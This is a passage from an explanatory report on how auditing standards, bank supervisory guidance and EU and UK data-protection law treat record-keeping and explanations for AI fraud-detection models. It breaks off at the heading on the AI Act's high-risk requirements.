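Many organisations already bear some of these costs. For *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people who work with algorithmic systems in various industries. In 87% of cases, their organisations automatically recorded information about the system, most often to monitor or improve its performance. Of the 58 respondents who said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 thought the change was positive. The respondents came from an online panel and most had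 five years' experience or less, so the figures may not be typical of banks or audit firms. Records kept to improve performance may also lack information a court would need.

Keeping more records can also do harm. A log of every payment shows where innocent people shop and travel. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) warns that an adversary with access to an audit trail could learn how a model works and attack it. A bank can reduce both risks by restricting access to the records and deleting them after a fixed period, but a stolen log would still be valuable to fraudsters.

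Cobbe and colleagues also warn that reviewers may miss what matters if an organisation records everything. They recommend keeping information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate and understandable to the people who will review it. For a fraud model, that could mean saving inputs, scores and model versions automatically for every case, but asking analysts for written reasons only when they block a payment or override the model. Developers would record their choices about data and labels once per version.

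Staff may resist even a modest requirement. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 23 people said that employees had tried to avoid or resist record-keeping, and 16% of organisations had found problems in their own records. One respondent described colleagues who changed large amounts of information to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit. An audit trail would expose this only if it logged every change to the records and those colleagues could not edit the log.

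## What auditing standards ask auditors to record

Binding standards already require auditors of company accounts to keep records. Most of these standards do not mention AI, but regulators have added guidance on applying them to AI tools. A firm that departs from the guidance breaks a rule only if it also fails to meet a standard.

### The experienced-auditor test

Audits of companies listed in the United States must follow *AS 1215*, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB sets the standards for these audits and inspects the audit firms. Under *AS 1215*, the audit file must contain enough information for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the engagement to understand the procedures, evidence and conclusions. It must also let that auditor determine who did the work, who reviewed it and when. The PCAOB modelled this test on one for US government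 audits.

The international standard, ISA 230, binds auditors in countries that have adopted it and sets almost the same test. It also requires that the reader be able to understand the important judgements behind the auditor's conclusions on significant matters.

AS 1215 defines an experienced auditor as someone who understands auditing and has studied the company's industry. The definition does not require knowledge of machine learning. The file therefore has to make the audit work understandable, but neither standard expressly requires that a reader be able to recalculate a model's score.

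Both audit firms in the previous section would probably fail this test. The one-line note about the M-score has no name or date and does not identify the accounts used. The firm with the complete log cleared its flag without opening the contracts, so an inspector would find a conclusion with no supporting evidence.

Three more detailed rules in AS 1215 affect how auditors should record a model's flags:

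- **Items inspected.** The file must identify the documents the auditor examined. A selection rule can be enough, such as all checks over $10,000 from the October disbursements journal, because anyone with the journal can repeat the selection. "All entries scoring above 0.8" can be repeated only with the same model and data, so it is safer to list the entries.
- **Contradictory information.** If information about a significant issue contradicts the auditor's final conclusion, it must stay on file. When revenue is such an issue, this could include a flag on a sale that the auditor later accepted as genuine.
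- **Missing records.** If the file does not show that somebody did the work, the auditor needs other persuasive evidence of it. An oral explanation alone does not count.

### Deadlines and retention

After issuing their report, auditors have a short period to assemble the final file. Once that period ends, they may add to the file but not remove anything.

| | AS 1215 (United States) | ISA 230 (international) |
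|---|---|---|
| Time to complete the file | 14 days after the report's release, or 45 days in some audits by smaller firms | Ordinarily no more than 60 days after the date of the report |
| Time to keep the file | 7 years from the report's release, or longer if the law requires | Ordinarily at least 5 years from the date of the report |
| Later additions | Must show the date, the author and the reason | Must show the date, the author, the reviewer and the reason |

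The international periods come from explanatory material that accompanies the standards, and national rules can be stricter.

In December 2026, the American deadline still depends on the size of the audit firm. Firms that issued audit reports for more than 100 companies in 2024 already have 14 days. For other firms, the 14-day limit applies to fiscal years that began on or after 15 December 2025. Before the change, all firms had 45 days, according to the Federal Register (2024). A small firm still has 45 days if the company's year ended on 30 September 2026, but every firm has 14 days for a year ending on 31 December 2026. A few amendments to the PCAOB's *AS 1215* take effect on 15 December 2026, but they do not affect the test or these periods.

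The shorter deadline was meant partly to leave less time for improper changes to the file, as Bramwell reported in *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly*. It does not stop anyone from writing a misleading note in the first place.

In the earlier example, a court's expert examines a flag after six years. An American firm would still be required to have the file, but a firm that followed only the international five-year minimum could have destroyed it.

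### The FRC's example of a journal-testing tool

The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), has given the most detailed explanation of how such rules apply to an AI tool. Its *AI in audit* (2025) describes an imaginary firm that builds a tool to find possibly fraudulent journal entries at a listed retailer. When the FRC published this guidance, it said the document adds no new regulatory requirements (FRC, 2025).

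The firm first has to choose between two models. One is a statistical method that adapts to each ledger and picks out entries unlike the rest. The other is a deep network that learns the client's usual patterns from its current and past data and picks out entries that depart from them. The FRC considers either appropriate.

With both models, the firm wants auditors to see which features made an entry look unusual, so that they can choose suitable follow-up work. For the deep network, the firm adds an explanation method such as SHAP or LIME. The FRC acknowledges that these methods relate inputs to outputs but do not show the network's internal processing.

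The firm trains the deep network from scratch for each client, carrying nothing over from other clients. It freezes the model before use, so the model does not keep learning during the audit.

The firm also keeps some of its older rules. An anomaly detector may miss entries that a client always posts to unusual accounts, because they are normal for that ledger, so a separate rule checks for combinations of accounts that the firm's specialists consider unusual. The firm gives each rule and the AI score a weight and sets a threshold above which auditors must follow up an entry. A slightly unusual entry that breaks no rule may fall below the threshold.

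Before using the tool, the audit team checks that the ledger is complete and accurate, and that each entry includes its date, time, author, description, value and accounts. The team then runs the tool and investigates every high-risk entry.

In the FRC's example, the team finds that some flagged entries have values that are unusual for their description and time of posting but are correct. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 300 entries described as "shop rent" are posted on the last evening of a month, ten for about £20,000 and 290 for about £50. The tool flags the ten. If £20,000 turns out to be the right rent, the suspicious entries are the 290 that the tool treated as normal.

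The team in the example examines the corresponding unflagged entries and finds that the transactions are genuine but wrongly described. It records why it considers none of the entries fraudulent and why it believes the errors do not extend further.

If the team had seen only a list of flagged entries, it might have checked the ten rents and stopped. The explanation plausibly helps here because the auditor has information the model lacks. But the FRC made up the case to illustrate its guidance, so it is not evidence that auditors would spot the problem in practice. A SHAP chart would also show separate contributions from value, description and time, and the auditor would have to work out that only the combination was unusual.

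### The audit file and the central records

The FRC suggests dividing the documentation between the file for each audit and the firm's central records.

| Subject | On the audit file | In central records |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Short description of the tool and how it contributes to the audit | Fuller description, the choice of model and its main design features |
| Version | Version number of the tool and model | When the firm approved and retired each version |
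| Suitability | Why the team thought the tool suitable and how it checked the data | Criteria for using the tool |
| Approval | Evidence that the firm approved the tool for this audit | Tests, certification and governance |
| Data and settings | Data or prompts entered and any changes to the settings | Sources of training and test data, and permission to use them |
| Results | How the team used the output | Training and guidance on interpreting it |
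| Explanation | Covered by the follow-up of results where relevant | How the design makes the tool appropriately explainable |

A firm can keep more of a tool's documentation centrally when it uses the tool in more audits. If the software allows only the latest approved version to run, the firm may document that control centrally and leave the version number out of the audit file. A reviewer would then have to work out the version from the date of the run and the central version history.

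These records would let a reviewer follow the auditors' work but not necessarily reproduce a score. The firm trains the deep network separately for each client, so two clients whose auditors use version 4.2 have different trained models. The FRC's list includes the version, settings and data, but not a saved copy of the trained model. Training the network again on the same data could give slightly different scores unless the firm had fixed and recorded the random starting values. The guidance also sets no period for keeping the central records, so a firm that wants to rerun an old model should set one itself.

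Tools from outside suppliers are harder to document. The FRC accepts that a firm may be unable to obtain a tool's full development history and may rely on independent assurance that the tool works. Some suppliers update a tool continuously without version numbers, and the firm then has to document how it makes sure the tool remains suitable. This documentation may satisfy the FRC, but nobody could later establish exactly which model had flagged an entry.

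### Approximate explanations and too much paperwork

The FRC defines explainability as how well people can understand a tool's behaviour or decisions, rather than its inner workings. It says appropriate explanations may be "approximate or post hoc", especially for neural networks, and that the level of explainability needed depends on how auditors use the tool.

This is reasonable for journal testing, where the explanation only suggests what to check and the evidence comes from contracts, invoices and bank records.

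Explanations of flags help much less when the tool misses a fraud. If a false sale scored just below the threshold, no auditor examined it and the audit file may contain nothing about it. To defend its approach, the firm would need its central records of how it tested the model and chose the threshold, and evidence that the audit team checked whether the tool suited the client.

The FRC also warns that excessive documentation can take time and resources away from work that would do more for audit quality. For example, if an auditor uses a language model to research a client's business and checks every result against the cited source, the FRC thinks less documentation of the tool may be appropriate, because the auditor is relying on the sources. Other AI tools, such as a chatbot that answers questions about the firm's methods, may not need to appear on the audit file.

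The FRC gives no figures for the cost of excessive documentation, but repeating the same technical description in hundreds of files would clearly add little. The case for brevity is weaker for data that software can save automatically, such as the score of every journal entry. These scores would show how close a missed entry had come to the threshold.

### What the 2026 guidance adds for generative and agentic AI

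The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (March 2026) covers language models and systems that carry out several steps towards a goal with some autonomy. It keeps the division between the audit file and central records. Most of the new material is about how a firm can make these tools reliable enough through design, testing, staff training and human review.

A firm should test a tool for its intended use, because a language model that summarises documents well may be poor at judging them. The FRC suggests retesting after updates that materially change performance, or when the firm wants to use the tool for something substantially different. Errors can grow as one component passes its output to another, so testing each component separately may not be enough.

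One of the FRC's examples is a tool that chooses sales contracts for auditors to examine:

1. The program divides each contract into numbered passages.
2. A language model extracts terms that may indicate risk, such as refunds or contingent payments, and cites the passages.
3. The model assesses terms that need judgement, for example whether the customer gains control of the goods gradually. If it is uncertain, it asks a person.
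4. A separate component combines the risk indicators into a weighted score.
5. The auditor tests every contract whose score is above the threshold.

In this example, the audit file records that the team used the tool, why the tool was suitable, which contracts it selected, which risk indicators each contract had and what tests the auditor carried out. The file therefore contains a reason for every selection. The final score works much like a readable points system, although a language model supplies most of the points. A reviewer can check a cited refund clause in the contract without knowing how the model found it.

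The auditor has to check whether the results as a whole fit what the team knows about the client, but not whether each contract was classified correctly. A contract could therefore go untested if the model misses its refund clause. The FRC relies mainly on testing before the tool's release to keep such errors acceptably rare, and it tells auditors to watch for signs of risk in the contracts the tool did not select.

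In another example, a language model summarises board minutes, but the auditor still has to read them. The auditor records in the file that the tool was used and how its output affected further work and conclusions.

The FRC also suggests that a tool could show its chain of thought, the intermediate steps a language model writes out, to reduce the risk of misinterpretation. But this text may leave out what determined the answer. Citations to the contract are safer because the auditor can check them independently.

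Repeated runs are also difficult to document because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. The 2025 guidance lets the team decide whether to document the key aspects of each run or only the last. If four runs identify a contract as risky and the fifth does not, a file containing only the fifth would be misleading. In an American audit, the rule on contradictory information could require the team to keep the earlier results if they concerned a significant issue.

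### The American amendments on technology-assisted analysis

The PCAOB has also amended its binding standards on audit evidence (AS 1105) and on responses to the risk of misstatement (AS 2301). The amendments deal with technology-assisted analysis, meaning analysis of electronic information with technology-based tools. They apply to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so the first calendar year they cover is 2026.

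The auditing standards do not address specific matters relating to AI or how a firm's quality control should evaluate its tools, according to the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024). But the notice describes a tool as specialised software that examines, sorts, filters and analyses transactions, which would include a fraud detector.

One amendment requires a procedure used for more than one purpose to achieve each of its objectives. Suppose an auditor scores all 280,000 entries in a ledger to find where the risk of fraud is greatest, then wants to use the same scores as evidence that the low-scoring entries are correct. The scoring would achieve only the first objective, because a low score shows that an entry resembles others in the ledger but not that the sale took place.

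Another amendment sets out what auditors should consider when they investigate items identified in a test of details, which examines individual items in an account. The PCAOB's earlier standards covered how to evaluate samples, but did not specify how to deal with items identified when auditors test selected entries or a whole population.

The amendments also cover information that a company receives from outside and passes to its auditor electronically, such as a file of bank payments. Paragraph .10A of the PCAOB's *AS 1105* requires the auditor to understand where the information came from and how the company handled it. The auditor must also test whether the company changed it, or test the relevant controls. These checks matter for fraud detection because a model that compares sales with bank receipts will not flag a discrepancy if a manager has altered both to match.

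The PCAOB (2025) issued a policy statement on applying this paragraph, and its staff then published *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information* (2025). The staff document states that it is not a rule and that the board has not approved it. Auditors must follow the paragraph itself, and they document the work under AS 1215.

### The revised international fraud standard

ISA 240, the binding international standard on fraud, requires the audit file to include the results of procedures that address the risk of managers overriding the company's controls. These procedures include the mandatory testing of journal entries.

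A revised ISA 240 applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so auditors of companies that report by calendar year will first use it for 2027. It requires evidence that the population of journal entries is complete. If a manager removes 50 false entries from the data before the auditor receives it, no model can flag them. One basic check is to add up the entries and see whether they explain the change in each account balance over the year.

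Most flags from a model are false alarms, so a high score alone does not amount to suspected fraud. Once the auditor finds supporting evidence, such as a forged delivery note, the standard's requirements for responding to suspected fraud apply. The file should therefore show both the score and what the auditor found when following up the flag.

### What American regulators plan next

The PCAOB has not yet issued dedicated guidance on AI. According to the November 2026 version of its *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, its staff plan to write guidance on "super intelligence", apparently the board's term for AI in general. This staff guidance would cover how companies use AI in their financial reporting and how auditors use it in their work, but it would not be a new standard.

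The board is also considering changes to its fraud standard, AS 2401. It is looking at how the standard should deal with new technology and whether to align it with the revised ISA 240. The staff are still preparing a project plan, so American auditors have no proposed text to work from.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) has issued a practice aid that covers AI in a client's financial reporting or controls and in the audit itself, according to *AICPA Practice Aid Provides Guidance to Auditors on AI Use* (Bramwell, 2026). This too is only guidance, so an auditor of a listed company who uses a fraud model this winter still has to meet the experienced-auditor test in AS 1215.

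## What bank supervisors ask about fraud models

Bank supervisors want to know whether a bank controls its fraud model for as long as the model is in use, whereas an audit file has to justify the work on one company's accounts. Banks call this ongoing control model risk management. Most supervisory texts on it are guidance, and the main American text changed in April 2026.

### One fraud model from inventory to retirement

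Suppose a bank builds a boosted ensemble that scores 5 million card payments a month, of which 750 are fraudulent. The model raises 6,000 alerts. The bank first enters it in an inventory, a central list of its models. *Guideline E-23*, from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), lists the items such an entry should contain. The table shows most of these items, with invented values.

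| Information | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and version | Card fraud score, version 2.3 |
| Origin and owner | Built in-house; head of card fraud |
| Reviewer and approver | Model validation team; model risk committee |
| Risk rating | High |
| In production since | 3 March 2026 |
| Data sources and dependencies | Card payment records; a vendor's rating of the customer's phone |
| Approved use | Choosing payments for review, but not closing accounts |
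| Limitation | Few frauds on business cards in the training data |
| Last and next review | February 2026; February 2027 |
| Monitoring status | No exceptions |

The developers also document the data, the assumptions and how to run the model. A validator then checks the model's design. For example, SHAP might rank "card replaced in the past week" as the most important input. Banks replace cards after a fraud is discovered, so the developers must have built the training data from records updated after the discovery. When they rebuild the data using only what the bank knew at the time of each payment, the model catches 60% of the frauds in the test, down from 80%.

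The validator can also compare the model with a simpler one. If a logistic regression caught 58% of the frauds with the same number of alerts, the developers would have to explain why the bank needs a model with hundreds of trees.

After launch, the bank monitors whether the model still works, but late fraud reports can make the model look better than it is. Suppose that a few months later the model catches only 375 of the month's 750 frauds, or 50%. Investigators confirm these 375 by telephone within days, but by the end of the month customers have reported only 150 of the frauds the model missed. The bank's figures therefore show 375 frauds caught out of 525, or 71%. The model seems to have improved since its validation, although it has become worse. To avoid this mistake, the bank can wait until most reports have arrived, or compare each month's figures with those from earlier months at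 the same stage.

None of these checks helps if the validator has no influence. American supervisors use the term "effective challenge" for criticism by people with the expertise to find problems, the independence to report them, and the standing in the bank to get the model changed.

### The American rewrite of April 2026

For fifteen years, the main American guidance on model risk was SR 11-7, a letter the Federal Reserve issued in April 2011. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA, 2025), which lobbies for retail banks, wanted the guidance clarified but still considered it an effective foundation for managing model risk, including for AI.

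On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that turn data into estimates | "Complex" methods of this kind, excluding simple arithmetic, fixed rules, and generative and agentic AI |
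| Banks it is aimed at | No general size limit | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Parts of validation | Conceptual soundness, monitoring, comparison with outcomes | The same three |
| How often to review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Documentation | Enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it works, its limits and its key assumptions | "Adequate" |

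The old documentation test, like the experienced-auditor test in AS 1215, was whether an outsider could follow the file. The new section on documentation has only two sentences, which say that documentation helps a bank keep operating, track recommendations and fix problems.

The change is smaller than these two sentences suggest, because the agencies also discuss documentation under validation. There they describe good practice as recording the model's design, including key choices, assumptions, judgements and the selection of data. The numbering of long-running frauds in the American accounting dataset, which greatly changed the published result, would be such a choice.

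Explanations have a minor role in the guidance. The agencies write that for some models, it may be more practical to use "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" than to evaluate the theory behind them. In the invented bank, the SHAP ranking is an interpretability measure and the logistic regression is a benchmark. Because the agencies wrote "or", a bank could follow the guidance by using only the regression, without explaining any scores.

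The agencies also let a bank use a model before validation is complete if the need is urgent, such as when a new type of fraud suddenly surges. The bank should tell those affected about the model's limitations and consider extra controls. For instance, it might let the new model raise alerts but not block payments.

A bank that uses a vendor's model may not receive the code or the training data. The agencies still consider it good practice for the bank to understand the model's design and performance and to compare its output with real outcomes.

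### Which parts of a fraud system count as a model

*American Banker*, a trade newspaper, includes fraud detection among the uses that the revised guidance governs, in American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*. But a modern fraud system can have several parts, and SR 26-2 does not treat them alike:

- A hand-written rule that flags purchases on two continents within an hour is outside the guidance, because it involves no statistical theory.
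- The boosted ensemble that scores the payment is inside it, since the guidance covers AI models that are neither generative nor agentic.
- A language model that summarises the alert for an investigator is outside it, and so is an AI agent that can freeze the account.

It is not always clear whether a tool counts as a model under the guidance. A bank that screens business borrowers with the M-score can calculate it in a spreadsheet, and the guidance excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic. But the score's weights come from a statistical model, so a cautious bank would probably treat the M-score as a model.

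The agencies expect a bank's own risk management to determine suitable controls for the excluded parts. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about AI by themselves.

OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, also withdrew several older documents, including the OCC's model risk handbook for examiners and a 2021 statement by the agencies on how the guidance applied to systems that look for money laundering. Those systems search for suspicious transfers, which often pass through the same accounts that fraudsters use to move stolen money. A statistical model used for this purpose now comes under the general guidance, with no separate statement on how to apply it.

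In the same bulletin, the agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI. Such a request asks banks and others for comments and often comes before new guidance. It was still only planned in June, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, and the agencies do not seem to have published it by early December 2026.

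### What happens if a bank ignores the guidance

SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies state that failure to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote refers to existing rules that already barred examiners from criticising a bank simply for departing from guidance. The statement therefore makes less legal difference than it may seem to, although its prominence could still affect how seriously banks take the document.

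Under an exception in the same footnote, supervisors may still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. An examiner could not object merely because the invented bank left its fraud model out of the inventory, but might have grounds to object if the bank lost track of which models it was running and large frauds went undetected as a result.

There is disagreement about how strong a case examiners need before they criticise a bank. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC issued a joint rule on unsafe practices and on the formal notices that examiners send to banks. The OCC (2026) said in its announcement that its measures would focus attention on the most significant risks. In October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, out of concern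 that these policies could obstruct the oversight of growing AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. A gap in a fraud model's documentation is unlikely to bring formal consequences on its own.

Smaller banks may get questions from state examiners. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and that in September 2026 their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners to use when inspecting AI. Many of these banks have far less than $30 billion in assets.

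### Canada, Britain and the Bank for International Settlements

Canada's Guideline E-23 applies from 1 May 2027 to federally regulated banks and insurers of every size. OSFI published the final text on 11 September 2025, according to Blakes' *OSFI Releases Final Guideline E-23 for Model Risk Management and AI Use*. The guideline covers AI, including generative systems. Its definition of a model also includes methods based on judgement, so the two-continents rule would probably count as a model in Canada. However, a bank may exempt negligible-risk models from most of the requirements.

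The guideline covers explanations more directly than SR 26-2 does. A bank should set explainability requirements when it develops a model, and these may depend on the model's purpose, its autonomy and its effect on customers. Reviewers should confirm that the outputs are "appropriately explainable", and the bank should give explanations to the people who need them. Friesen (2026), in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, describes this as having to prove how AI makes its decisions. That slightly overstates the requirement, since the bank chooses the level of explanation and OSFI does not require an explanation for every payment.

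Under E-23, a bank should also document where the data used to build a model came from, and keep a retired model and its documentation for a period the bank chooses. OSFI wants the old model kept as a benchmark or a fallback. Its list of required information includes nothing about individual decisions. For example, the inventory entry above shows that version 2.3 was running in April 2026, but not what score it gave a particular customer.

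The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority published its model risk principles in 2023, and they took effect in May 2024. They apply to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, but cover all the models those banks use. When a bank rates a model's complexity, it may consider explainability. The documentation should allow an independent expert to understand the model and replicate its results, which is a stricter test than either American version. To meet this test for the boosted ensemble, a bank would have to keep the training data, settings and random seed.

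*Managing explanations* (2025) is a discussion paper from the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks. It notes that existing rules on model risk rarely mention explainability, although many assume it. Because methods such as SHAP can be inaccurate and unstable, the paper suggests that supervisors might accept a less explainable model if it performs better and the bank adds suitable safeguards. This is reasonable for fraud detection, where a better model directly reduces losses, but a bank should first check that a more explainable model performs worse.

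| Text | Explanation | Record of the model | Record of each decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 (United States) | One option in validation | Yes, in general terms | Not mentioned |
| E-23 (Canada) | Yes, at a level that depends on the use | Yes, with a detailed list | Not expressly |
| Model risk principles (Britain) | A factor in rating complexity | Yes, enough to replicate results | Not expressly |
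| *Managing explanations* (international) | Yes, but balanced against performance | As part of ordinary model risk management | Not its subject |

These texts only partly support the claim that supervisors demand an audit trail. In them, supervisors mainly ask for records of models, but the earlier case for traceability also depends on records of what happened to individual payments.

A bank that follows supervisors' guidance will collect some of the records it needs to resolve a customer's complaint. To compare a model's output with real outcomes, it has to save each payment's score and find out later whether the payment was fraudulent. But it could do this without saving the inputs, the threshold or the analyst's reasons, so the complaint might still be impossible to resolve.

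### The OCC's framework for generative and agentic AI

On 4 November 2026, the OCC announced a framework to help its examiners evaluate the systems that SR 26-2 leaves out (*Super Intelligence*, 2026). The OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, following an executive order. The framework explicitly covers fraud detection, among other uses.

The November framework proposes rating a system by the consequences of failure, how much authority it has and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how advanced its technology is. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts (OCC, 2026). A fixed rule that freezes accounts could therefore deserve close attention under the framework, even though the April guidance does not count it as a model.

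Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability as one of several factors a bank may weigh when it rates a use of AI. The law firm adds that a bank may consider how to manage the data a system creates, such as prompts, outputs and logs. Documentation and auditability form a separate component of the OCC's framework. The framework presents explanations and records as points for examiners to consider and creates no new requirements for banks.

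The campaign group Better Markets thinks the OCC's AI guidance is too weak and ignores the risk of unfair lending when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The OCC holds that existing legal duties apply whatever technology a bank uses.

### How much human review is worth

Supervisors also disagree about how far human review can make up for an opaque or autonomous system. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that American regulators have been asking banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems.

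The OCC's framework distinguishes two kinds of human control. A human in the loop approves an output before the bank acts on it, while a human on the loop watches the system and can step in. The choice may depend on the possible harm, how easily the bank can reverse a decision, and how many decisions there are. A phone call can usually fix a blocked card payment. Freezing a company's account on payday can do more lasting damage, so the case for requiring human approval first is stronger.

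*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, have questioned how useful a human in the loop is and suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more. The British principles already ask banks to make a named senior manager responsible for model risk.

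Reviewing every decision is impractical, as the invented bank shows. In the 2022 experiment, analysts who saw the model's score took an average of 51 seconds per payment. At that rate, the bank would need nearly 500 full-time analysts to review all 5 million payments, while reviewing only the 6,000 alerts would take 85 hours a month. But even flawless review of the alerts would not catch the 300 or more frauds a month that the model misses, because nobody looks at those payments.

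Analysts reviewing the alerts also make many mistakes. In that experiment, those who saw the score still missed half the frauds. Their mistakes cost 8.9% of possible revenue on the experiment's regret measure, which weights a missed fraud at three times its price and an honest sale at four times. With 15 frauds in every 100 payments, all of equal value, approving everything would have cost (3 × 15) / (4 × 85), or about 13%, on the same measure. Human review was worth paying for, but a supervisor could not rely on it to correct a bad model.

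Making an executive accountable has a weakness too, because the executive may know no more about individual decisions than the supervisor does. If the bank records the score, the analyst's decision and the outcome for each alert, the executive can at least see how often the analysts corrected the model and how often they overruled it when it was right.

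## What data-protection, credit and AI law require

Auditing standards and supervisory guidance tell auditors and banks how to work, but they give few rights to the people and companies that a model flags. Those rights come from other laws, and they differ a great deal between three invented cases:

- Clara is abroad, and her bank's model blocks her card payment for a hotel.
- David applies for a loan, and the lender refuses because a program suspects that he altered his payslip.
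- An auditor's model flags the accounts of a company whose receivables have risen sharply.

| | Clara's payment | David's loan | The company's accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data-protection law | Explanation if the decision was fully automatic and serious enough | Explanation if the decision was fully automatic | No rights for the company |
| EU AI Act | No explanation | Explanation if a high-risk credit model contributed, in practice from December 2027 | No explanation |
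| EU payment law | Usually a notice with reasons | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| US credit law | Usually does not apply | Specific reasons | Reasons only if a lender refuses the company credit |

### Fully automatic decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's law on data about living people. Its Article 22 restricts decisions made solely by computer that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The GDPR's preamble mentions fraud prevention as a purpose for which a law could authorise these decisions. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human review and contest the decision. Article 15 gives people the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

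Article 22 sets no threshold in euros. Clara's blocked payment may not be serious enough for it to apply, particularly if one phone call solves the problem. It would very probably apply if the bank froze her account for a week and she missed her rent.

The EU's second Payment Services Directive will probably help Clara more. A bank that blocks a card must tell the customer why, unless doing so would compromise security or break another law. If it refuses a single payment, it must give the reasons where possible and explain how to correct any factual mistake. "We blocked an unusual foreign payment" would probably be enough, so Clara may learn what the bank found suspicious but not how its model works.

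The company has no rights under the GDPR, because figures about a company are not personal data. The accountant who posted a flagged journal entry does, because the entry includes the accountant's name. But Article 22, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, is unlikely to help the accountant, because an auditor normally investigates before anyone acts on the flag.

### When a score counts as a decision

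The organisation that calculates a score often isn't the one that acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely a person is to meet payment commitments. In *Case C-634/21 OQ v. Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA case, a German court asked whether Article 22 of the GDPR covers such a score when the lender relies heavily on it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in December 2023 that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score automatically and a lender draws strongly on that score. Otherwise an applicant could be left without an explanation, because the agency could say that the lender made the decision, and the lender could say that it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

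The same reasoning could apply to companies that sell fraud scores. Suppose a lender buys a score for the risk that an application contains false information, and refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a high score. The score then all but determines the lender's decision, and the vendor may have to give David an explanation. If the lender made its own enquiries and refused only 40, the argument would be much weaker.

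The Court did not set a percentage. It is also less clear whether the ruling covers a bank whose analysts routinely approve whatever the bank's own model suggests. A record of how often the analysts overrule the model would be good evidence on that question.

### What counts as an adequate explanation

In the second case, a mobile phone company refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She asked how the check worked, but the information she received suggested that her credit was good, so it did not explain the refusal. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the GDPR, and another asked the EU's court what the firm had to provide.

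In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) ruled that the firm must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or algorithm is not enough (Mondaq, *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*), and neither is a detailed description of every step. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

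That suggestion amounts to a counterfactual explanation. David might learn, for example, that the lender would have accepted him if his payslip had matched his employer's records. A list of SHAP values would probably be less suitable, because it doesn't show what would have changed the outcome. An explanation from a second model that only imitates the lender's model could also fail the test if it describes a procedure the lender didn't apply.

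The GDPR does not expressly require organisations to save every score. But a lender that has kept neither David's data nor the version of the model that assessed him will find it hard to explain what it "actually applied". The ruling therefore gives organisations a strong reason to keep records, although the GDPR also forbids them from storing personal data for longer than necessary.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* reports that the Court found Austrian law in breach of EU law for generally denying people access to information if it would endanger a trade secret. A firm that claims secrecy must instead give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests in each case. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*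 describes this as an in camera procedure, in which the judge can examine the information in private. A vendor can therefore keep its model from David while still having to show the disputed information to the authority or court.

The UK has since loosened its own version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows fully automatic decisions in more situations, with tighter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must still tell people about these decisions and let them comment, contest the result and obtain a human review. The two EU rulings do not bind British courts, though judges may take them into account.

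In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that a lender could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act, discussed below, leave the GDPR unchanged.

### What the AI Act requires for high-risk systems

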